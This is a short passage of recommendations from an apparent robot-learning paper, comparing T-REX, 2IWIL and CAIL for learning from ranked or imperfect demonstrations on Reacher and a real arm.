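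- If rankings are plentiful and the goal is to outperform every demonstrator, use T-REX in a simulator where someone can watch for exploits. CAIL's Reacher tests give no support for using it with only a handful of rankings.
- If raters can give reliable numeric scores, use 2IWIL, which needs no bilevel training.
- CAIL fits the case where the data includes outright failures, a short ranking is the only feedback, and a simulator can supply the training runs. Its lead on Reacher and the real arm over 2IWIL, which had to use converted ranks, gives this choice some support. On a real robot, the 39-hour run is a reason to try the other options first.
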